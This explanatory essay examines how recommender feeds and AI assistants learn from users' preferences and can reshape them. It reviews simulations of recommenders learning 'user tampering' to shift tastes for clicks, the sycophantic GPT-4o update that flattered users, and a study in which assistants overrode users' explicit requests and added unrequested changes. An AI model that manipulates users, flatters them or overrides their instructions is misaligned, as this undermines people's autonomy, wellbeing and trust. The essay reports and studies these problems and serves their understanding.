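# Protecting the Formation of Human Preferences When AI Systems Learn From and Shape Them

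## How AI systems learn preferences and change them

Many AI systems infer people's preferences from what they do or say, and then act on the result. Recommender systems, such as TikTok's feed, choose which items to show a user, usually based on predicted clicks, viewing time or ratings. Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT use a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to answer, advise or act for a user. Both affect what their users read, watch and talk about, which can change what they want over time. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because its usual methods take people's preferences as the target. It also matters for law, because several legal systems protect the development of personality and freedom of thought.

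*TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) describes how Amy Russell, 35, recognised herself in TikTok videos about living with ADHD. After two years of watching them, she saw a doctor, got a diagnosis and started medication, which she says changed her life for the better. She then wanted fewer of the videos but could not get rid of them. Ace Bannon, 19, from Utah, became curious about autism because several of his friends were autistic. The more he watched, the more of his feed the topic took up, until he was getting video after video of autistic adults describing childhood trauma and wanted his old feed back.

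The Washington Post, which reported both stories, collected viewing histories covering 14.8 million videos from nearly 900 American users. Its reporters counted the videos on a topic among the 50 shown before and the 50 shown after a given video, and compared the change when users watched that video with the change when they skipped it. On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the system works. Even if the figures are right, they describe only the feed. Nobody measured whether Russell or Bannon came to want these videos more than before, and both ended up wanting fewer. But it is plain enough that the software picked up an interest from behaviour, showed more videos that matched it, and so collected more of the same behaviour.

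### How recommenders learn from behaviour

X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its current recommender in January 2026, as the marketing trade outlet PPC Land reported, so its workings are unusually easy to describe. The software takes the record of what a user has engaged with and a set of candidate posts. For each post it predicts the probability of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, muting and blocking. It then combines the predictions into a weighted score, which in its simplest form looks like this:

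score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Unwelcome actions such as blocking carry negative weights, and posts with high scores go to the top.

This software infers what a user wants from her behaviour, an approach economists call revealed preference. She never tells it directly, except by pressing a "not interested" button. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that platforms have largely dropped users' own ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. When they have little data about a user, many systems assume that people who behave alike also like the same things.

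Users can only click on what a recommender system displays, so its later training data consist of reactions to its earlier selections. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that items near the top get more traffic, which moves them higher still, and that in simulations popular items become more popular while the rest become less so. This loop may distort only the system's estimate of a user's tastes, but the extra viewing may also change the tastes themselves. Franklin and colleagues think it often does, because people frequently come to like things after doing them. Experiments are needed to establish how much real feeds have this effect.

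### How assistants learn from ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a language model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on good answers written by people or other models. Then the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Human judgments supply much of the scoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare responses and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual assumption behind this step: the chance that a person picks an option grows exponentially with the value she places on it. For two responses A and B, that gives

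P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U is the value of a response to the rater and β is her reliability. She is equally likely to pick either response when β is 0, and almost always picks the one she values more when β is very high. Training estimates values of U that would make the recorded choices likely. For example, if β is 1 and raters prefer A about 73 times in 100, the value of A is about 1 higher than that of the other response.

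The meaning of U depends on the question raters are asked. Paid raters usually judge a response against a criterion, such as how well it follows instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such judgments are not the raters' own preferences as users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ordinary users come closer to showing what people like. Assistants now also adapt to individuals after training. According to ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini have memory features that draw on a user's earlier activity, and Microsoft has announced similar ones for Copilot. The formula treats U as something the rater already has and contains no term for a conversation that changes it.

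### Preferences, beliefs and choices

A preference is a person's ranking of options, whether stated or shown in choices. Franklin and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any mental process that produces liking or disliking. Unlike a belief about how the world is, a preference is about how a person wants it to be. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they should and should not change. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has a meta-preference, as does a student who is happy to be argued out of her views but not tricked out of them.

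Preference change is a lasting difference in what a person wants, and it is easy to confuse with a changed choice. Suppose a canteen moves the fruit to the front and sells more of it. If the diners return to cake as soon as the fruit moves back, the canteen changed only their choices. If they are still buying fruit elsewhere six months later, it probably changed what they want. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that a system can also shift preferences with no immediate effect on behaviour, which a regulator who looks only at behaviour would miss.

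New information changes what people want as a means to something else. A woman who learns that her usual brand of ladder collapses will stop wanting it, though she wants a safe ladder as much as ever. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish these cases from genuine value change, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Changes in preference also differ in depth, and a change in what someone craves tonight is smaller than a change in their identity. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes passing wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values.

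Preferences and changes in them are hard to measure. Choices reveal preferences only if one assumes something about how rational the chooser is, and questionnaires can affect the answers people give. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and they often value an option more highly after choosing it. Surveying people before and after they use an AI system may therefore cause part of the change that the surveys record.

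### Why a movable target troubles alignment

If a person's preferences stay fixed, a system can raise her satisfaction only by serving her better. A system that can influence her preferences can also do so by changing what she wants.

In an invented example, a viewer prefers long documentaries, and the best ones on a platform give her 6 points of satisfaction an evening. Short clips would give her 3, but they would give a devoted fan 9 because the platform has so many of them. A system that judges each evening by her taste at the time and maximizes the total over a year may do best by accepting some poor evenings while it turns her into a fan of clips. Her satisfaction then rises from 6 to 9 by her new taste, but falls from 6 to 3 by her old one. The satisfaction figures are the same whether she found a pleasure she had been missing or lost one she valued.

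An influence incentive is a feature of a system's objective that rewards it for changing the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes it as an incentive to shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The system can change users without anyone intending it to. This can also happen without an influence incentive, since a system that merely picks the next video well can change a viewer's taste as a by-product.

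Users' approval can mislead even over a few days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model after a trial in which users seemed to like it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and called the release "the wrong call". The company could compare the update with what it thought a good assistant should do. When a system has also changed the user's standards, her approval is even weaker evidence.

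### The baseline problem

Economists argued about this long before recommender systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Finding him the shirts helps him if the demons arrived on their own, but if he cultivated them himself and each purchase stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes his 1958 conclusion: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

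In his reply, *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek wrote that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. He argued that we learn the rest, including our enjoyment of music and literature, from what we see around us, so anyone who dismisses learned desires must also dismiss culture.

Hayek is surely right that other people shape our preferences. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers all do, and some institutions do it on purpose. Kanwal and Tran mention moral education and public health work against smoking. Being unchanged by others therefore cannot be the test of an acceptable preference, because no adult's preferences would pass. But some ways of acquiring a want may still be better than others, and Hayek's reply does not answer Galbraith's narrower worry that the party that profits from satisfying a want has also produced it.

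Judging an influence on a person's preferences seems to require a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed without the influence. Baselines are hard to establish. Without TikTok, for example, Russell may never have got her diagnosis. The alternative is rarely neutral either, since a teenager without a feed may pick up his tastes from television advertising. And people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, so leaving their preferences undisturbed can preserve a harm. Even if we knew the baseline perfectly, we could only use it to measure how large an influence was, not to decide whether it was wrong.

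One might instead judge the influence by how it works. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. It defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief.

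Two experiments in their review fall fairly clearly on opposite sides of this distinction. In one, 2,190 people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI system over three turns. Their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. In the other, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their views moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant.

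Most cases are less clear, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. They also expect measures against manipulation to limit useful educational and emotional applications. The distinction also fits beliefs better than wants. An argument can show someone that a belief is false, but it is less clear what argument could show her that she ought to love jazz. Much of a good upbringing consists of habit and example rather than argument. Her later endorsement of a want does not show that the influence behind it was legitimate if the same influence produced the endorsement.

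### Preference lock-in

A designer who serves people's preferences as they are, to avoid changing them, risks the opposite problem, preference lock-in, which means holding a person to past preferences by continuing to serve and reinforce them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that satisfies current wants too well may remove the friction that makes people reconsider. People often have to try things to discover what they value, and in the economic model of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), they can keep misjudging the alternatives when their experience varies too little.

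*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested something close to lock-in. Six language models each spent ten rounds discussing an employee's removal with a simulated executive. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the direction of the conversation. The models delivered it in 197 of 270 runs, but GPT‑5.5 did so every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4 of 45 runs. When Yang retested five of the models without the earlier conversation, they delivered it every time. More than a third of the delivered texts contained unrequested changes.

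Yang also had 360 people work with a scripted assistant on a fictional investment, withdraw from it, and ask for a cancellation letter. When the assistant supplied a suspension letter instead, 75% sent it, including 11 people who still said they meant to cancel. The participants had no money at stake, and a single instruction may not express a lasting preference. The study is therefore evidence that an assistant's picture of a user can override her current request, but only indirect evidence that it would keep her preferences from changing.

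A user's latest instruction is not always the one to follow. In Yang's collection of user reports, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant honoured this meta-preference and declined, and the programmer was delighted. When a person changes her answer, a system has to work out whether she has reconsidered or is merely inconsistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that this requires knowing why the answer changed.

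### The legal idea

Most legal rules about influence protect choices. A court can set aside a contract obtained by fraud or threats, and a regulator can fine a company for a misleading advertisement. In such cases, courts and regulators take the person as given and ask whether she decided freely. Some laws also protect how a person comes to be who she is. German constitutional law includes a right to the free development of personality. Human rights law gives absolute protection to the *forum internum*, the inner sphere of thought and belief. Some rules on media and chatbots protect children because their characters are still forming.

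Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to consult assistants even when choosing life goals, so that assistants end up "influencing who we want to be and to become". If a judge could examine only separate decisions, and each was free, the judge might find nothing wrong even though the person making them had slowly changed. This makes the older doctrines attractive for AI, but it is less clear whether they can do better. Constitutional and human rights primarily bind governments, so a claim about a private company's product usually also depends on a protective duty, under which the state must protect the right against private parties as well as respect it.

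### Four requirements for a standard

A usable standard for illegitimate influence, whether it comes from law or from alignment research, has to do four things.

1. It separates clear cases. A companion chatbot that begs its user not to delete it and a teacher who gives a pupil a love of chemistry both work on what someone wants. A standard that condemns both of them, or neither, is useless.

2. It spares education and honest argument. Exempting human teachers would not be enough, since people also learn from AI tutors and argue with assistants.

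3. Someone can check it with obtainable evidence. The Washington Post had to rely on volunteers' viewing histories and still ended up with disputed figures about the feed alone. A test that depends on the life a user would otherwise have led may be correct in principle and never produce a verdict.

4. It can guide a designer in advance. Before the GPT‑4o release, OpenAI had favourable test results on one side and, on the other, a few expert testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off. Its staff needed a standard they could apply that week, to a model whose long-term effects on users nobody had yet seen.

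## Recommender systems that gain from changing their users

A recommender system can have an influence incentive even if nobody at the company that runs it has thought about changing users' tastes. Suppose a feed has two kinds of item, calm and provocative. The user clicks on 30% of the calm items, however many she sees. At first she clicks on 20% of the provocative ones, but each one she sees raises that rate by one percentage point, up to 60%.

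If the software always picks the item most likely to get a click right now, it shows something calm, which has a 30% chance, rather than the alternative, which has a 20% chance. The user's tastes don't change, so it makes the same choice every time. After 100 items, it has collected about 30 clicks.

Now let the software maximize the total over all 100 items. Its best plan is to show provocative items from start to finish. The click rate climbs from 20% to 60% over the first 41 items and stays there for the other 59:

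(0.20 + 0.21 + … + 0.60) + 59 × 0.60 = 16.4 + 35.4 = 51.8 clicks

The first ten provocative items get about half a click less in total than calm ones would, but later items make up the difference, and the running totals draw level at item 21. A system that plans only 20 items ahead therefore gains nothing by showing them, while one that plans 100 ahead gains 22 clicks. Engineers often set how far ahead a system plans with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of each further step into the future. At 0, only the next click counts. In an endless version of this feed, the provocative plan has the higher discounted total once the factor passes about 0.91.

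The engineers designed the system to pursue clicks and decided to count later ones too, which sounds like the more responsible choice. Because the user's clicks depend on what she has already seen, this objective gives the system an incentive to change her tastes, even though the code never refers to them. If exposure did not change her, or if her interest in provocative items stopped rising at 30%, the system would gain nothing by planning ahead.

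Judged by the taste she started with, those 100 items are worth only 20 clicks, ten fewer than the calm feed.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) offered an early formal treatment of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They regard the second as a form of cheating, because the recommender changes the task it was supposed to solve.

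Krueger and colleagues also distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. A system has an incentive to change users whenever doing so would raise its score. The incentive stays hidden if the learning method could never discover this, for example because it optimizes only one step ahead. Many designers rely on the incentive staying hidden, often without knowing it. Krueger and colleagues asked whether an ordinary change in training could lead a system to act on a hidden incentive.

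The change they studied is population-based training, in which engineers train many copies of a system side by side and, at regular intervals, replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learns only from immediate results, but the selection can favour copies whose earlier actions have begun to improve their current results.

The first test was a very small game in which the software plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the software's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Software that counts only the current round should never cooperate. It almost never did with ordinary training, but it often did with population-based training and a large population.

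They then built a toy news site. Its simulated readers come in several types, each with a level of interest in every kind of article and a level of loyalty to the site. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top of the page for one type of reader, that type becomes more interested in the article's topic. Their loyalty rises or falls depending on how much they already liked the topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a reader will click.

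Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but readers' interests also moved faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not gain from changing their users.

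The simulation by Krueger and colleagues shows that, if news sites change their readers, a change in training can enlarge the effect while the official performance measure stays the same. It cannot show whether news sites do change their readers because, as the researchers acknowledge, they built the drift into the environment. The simulation also illustrates a problem for anyone who studies real platforms. A site whose remaining readers all love outrage may have converted the others or driven them away, and only conversion is preference change.

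As a remedy, they proposed rotating the copies between separate environments so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small game but failed on the news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan ahead, unlike the systems Krueger and colleagues studied, which were supposed to be short-sighted. These recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring the most reward over time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that such a recommender might learn to change its users' interests as well as serve them.

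Kasirzadeh and Evans made the warning precise with a causal diagram. In one path, a recommendation affects the user's clicks, which affect the system's reward, as the designers intended. In another, the recommendation changes the user's opinions, which then affect later clicks and reward. If the system can get more reward through the second path, it can learn to change users' opinions, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering.

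To determine whether a particular system has actually learned to exploit tampering, they compare its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system exploits tampering. This definition is attractive because it depends on why the system recommends something, not on how much the user changes. However, it requires a population whose preferences cannot change, which exists only in a simulation.

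Their five simulated users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each is represented only by the probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts, which are 40%, 10% and 10% for the strongly left-wing user. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts grows by a random factor, up to a cap of 75%. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts. The centrist does not react to either.

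The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward each action will eventually lead to, with a discount factor of 0.999. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what type of user they were. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they had by then come to like more. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, while the centrist user got centrist posts. The same phases appeared with new users not encountered in training.

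Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best record. It earned about as much reward as the tampering strategy. They find this alarming because training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also means that tampering gained very little in this simulation, so a company in the same position could give it up and lose almost nothing.

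The result assumes that seeing posts from the other side strengthens people's existing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they call their version greatly simplified. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in a simulation that represents each person as three click probabilities, but the differences matter a great deal when asking what happened to a real user.

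### Estimating and penalizing the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that a company predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The company would then penalize the recommender in training for changes that nobody has reason to trust.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a user's taste and each item are directions on a circle, and the user values an item more the closer it lies to her taste. She chooses from a list with the same kind of exponential rule that developers use to model raters' choices between an assistant's answers. Her taste then drifts towards tastes she expects the feed to satisfy, an idea they adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose convenient preferences. All users start near 130 degrees. People choose more predictably at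 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from users who end up there.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-term engagement. They then trained a second version of each with the penalty. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

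| Recommender | By current taste | By initial taste | By taste under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planning system without a penalty gets the most engagement, but its users' choices have slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely fixes this, but it lowers engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is less than even the short-sighted system gets. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, though few companies would consider a loss of that size slight.

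These figures depend on the users' true tastes, which no platform knows. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to infer users' tastes and predict how they would respond to a new recommender. The model overestimated the unpenalized planning system's total, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked it well below the penalized version, at 14.87. That ranking may be enough for a designer who has to choose between two systems before release.

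As with the earlier simulations, the result follows partly from the setup. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning system would gain by changing people's tastes, and they say real settings may lack this feature. They also had to assume a rule connecting tastes to choices, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change.

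The random-feed baseline deserves more suspicion than the rest. It is meant to approximate how people's tastes would develop if they could survey everything on offer and choose freely. But a random feed in which half the items are provocative would bring the invented user from the start of this section to the 60% ceiling after about 80 items. Measured against that baseline, a system that turned her into a fan of provocation would appear almost harmless.

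A random feed also draws on posts that people wrote partly in response to earlier rankings, so removing the algorithm for one user does not undo its effect on what gets posted. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone.

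### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers can randomly vary the feed on real platforms and measure the effects, although they cannot observe users' tastes directly. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. Participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

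Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and somewhat more conservative. An index of all their political attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance and wellbeing did not change, and neither did their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

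Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. In 2020, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced the algorithmic feed on both platforms with a chronological one. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes also stayed the same. These results don't establish that feed algorithms have no political influence.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. People who switched to the algorithm on X began to follow more conservative activists, and posts from followed accounts keep appearing in the chronological feed too. The researchers found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. So turning an algorithm off may not reveal the effects it has already had.

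This is the best evidence so far that a large platform's ranking has a lasting effect on its users, but it doesn't quite show that their preferences changed. A person's ranking of policy issues is a preference, but her view of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, which also shifted, is closer to a belief. The researchers surveyed people while the assigned feeds were still running, so nobody knows whether the new priorities lasted after the algorithmic feed ended. Users do tend to keep following the same accounts, though partly because unfollowing takes effort. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from everyone else.

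Other researchers have kept the algorithm and changed what it favours. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rerank posts hostile to democracy or to the other party in the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After ten days with fewer such posts near the top, the gap in users' warmth toward the two parties had narrowed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

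Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. For up to six months around the same election, a browser extension gave some participants one of five alternative feed rankings, while the rest kept the normal ranking. The alternatives included moving up compassionate posts and adding news from a politically diverse set of outlets.

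Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees. That change is tiny for any one person, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in American polarization, which has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They expect the effect on polarization to be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who post would also adapt.

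Adding diverse news produced one of the two clearest reductions in polarization. This is some evidence against the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulated users, although articles from reputable outlets are a milder form of exposure to opposing views than partisan posts. The same change also made people report worse experiences on the platforms, even though, by the researchers' standards, it somewhat benefited them and their country. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and such algorithms still influence users even when the intentions are good.

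Reducing toxic content in a feed does not always lower user satisfaction. In an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky (Northwestern University, 2026), each user got an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less room to extreme users and toxic posts. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

Several of the largest experiments mainly measure behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one on Netflix, with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, the researchers made certain categories, such as films or unscripted shows, appear more often in each group's recommendations. This works well for learning how recommendations redirect viewing, but it measures choices rather than lasting tastes.

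*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that replaced the algorithm with random posts on a TikTok-like platform in India with 8 million users. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing Carroll and colleagues' random feed on real people. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mostly because the people most interested in such posts used the platform less. When they came across toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before, so their interest evidently did not depend on the algorithm continuing to supply them. The experiment cannot easily show whether the algorithm had helped to create that interest, because it began with existing users.

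A rise in engagement may not mean that people have come to like something. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports research in which X's algorithm favoured posts that went against users' stated values. The researchers suspect this is because users reply to posts they disagree with. If so, the user in the invented feed might click on 60% of provocative items because she wants to argue with them, and her click count would be the same as if she liked them.

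None of these experiments tested people again after a long period on an ordinary feed. A proper test for lasting change would give two groups different feeds for several months, return both to the same feed, and compare what they choose and what they say they want six months later. It would also ask participants whether they welcome the change. Such an experiment would be expensive, and many participants would drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, the researchers could use only 9,386, and the final survey drew 3,739 responses. A platform could run the experiment far more easily than outside researchers could.

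### How far ahead real systems plan

The most worrying simulated results come from software that optimizes over a whole series of recommendations, which many real recommenders don't do. X's current system, for example, ranks each post by the predicted reactions to it. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described recommenders as traditionally short-sighted but saw a growing trend towards optimizing long-term engagement, with YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the research.

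Planning ahead is also much harder on a real platform than in a simulation. To discover the provocative strategy in the simulated feed, software has to connect a click on item 60 with items it showed long before. On a real platform, weeks may pass between the two, and friends, news or a new job may also influence the user in that time. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system had only three sources to choose from and could be trained on the same five users as often as necessary. They also deliberately chose a form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best strategy eventually, whereas the versions that can handle industrial amounts of data may not find it.

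There is some evidence that platforms do not always maximize the time people spend on them. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test alternative rankings, which slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 0.3 minutes a day. Because outsiders raised the time people spent on X without trying to, X's own ranking was probably not maximizing it, at least on desktop computers.

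This offers limited reassurance, because a system can change tastes without planning to. Suppose the short-sighted system in the invented feed shows a provocative item one time in ten to keep its estimates up to date. After about 110 items, the user has seen 11 provocative ones, and her click rate for them has reached 31%. Provocative items are now the better choice even for software that optimizes only for the next click. If the system's estimates track her changing click rate, it switches to provocative items, which raises the rate to 60%. She ends up with the same tastes as if the system had planned the change, even though it has no influence incentive.

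In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender similarly pulled users towards the same region as the planning one, but less strongly. In their small game, Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learning system a discount factor of 0, so it had no incentive to increase rewards in later rounds, yet in three of five runs it still settled on cooperating most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before, and it credited that reward to the present move. A recommender could make the same error if it shows someone provocative posts for weeks and then treats her acquired interest as proof that such posts were right for her all along.

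A company's own testing can also favor recommenders with profitable long-term effects on users, even when each recommender is short-sighted. Netflix routinely runs experiments on changes to its recommender. If a company tests two short-sighted versions of a feed for several weeks and keeps the one with more viewing at the end, it may be selecting the version that changed its users in a profitable way. This closely resembles population-based training, with product managers doing the selecting. Someone who read only the winning version's code would not see this selection, because the code just predicts the next click.

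A rule against long-horizon objectives would therefore prohibit the planner in the invented feed but allow the short-sighted system that changes the same user just as much. A stricter rule could require systems to keep people's tastes as they are, but Krueger and colleagues caution against confusing this with removing a system's incentive to change people. People can still change when the system has no such incentive, for example because they have come across a good argument. A system with an incentive to preserve their preferences would have to work against those changes too.

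## AI assistants trained on what users approve of

An assistant can earn approval by giving a better answer or by giving the answer the user hoped for. Developers know this, so they seldom train a model on users' approval alone. They add other signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe, and weight each one.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan. A signal for quality gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. A signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If w is the share of the total that comes from users, the replies score

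candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The candid reply scores higher than the flattering one when w is below 0.4. At w = 0.3, the candid reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.66. At w = 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.70. A company can therefore train a flattering model without anyone intending to, just by giving more weight to user approval, which is usually an informative signal. Because training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely every time, even a small difference in score can lead the model to flatter users regularly.

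Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts warrant. Training on user approval usually scores one reply or a short exchange, so it doesn't reward a model for shaping a user's preferences over months, as training a feed for long-term engagement can. But a reply can still influence the person who is about to rate it, and people then talk to the finished model for months.

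### The GPT‑4o update

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Roughly the same thing happens in the business-plan example when w passes 0.4.

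*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people, but OpenAI chose it because of the usage figures. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

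After OpenAI released HH, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a Reddit post by someone the chatbot had congratulated for stopping their medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a user who wrote that, after an hour, the model began insisting the user was a divine messenger. People post such exchanges because they are startling, so we can infer little from them about how often the model behaved this way.

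In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But planning further ahead also gave the simulated recommenders an incentive to change their users. A longer horizon helps only if what is being measured is worth increasing. If people return every day because they have come to depend on the assistant, then training it to increase return visits rewards it for that dependence.

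The problem continued even after the withdrawal. OpenAI restored the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seemed to include when he called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. GPT‑5, a less validating model, became the default only in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Such reporting cannot establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, since people who are already unwell may also turn to it.

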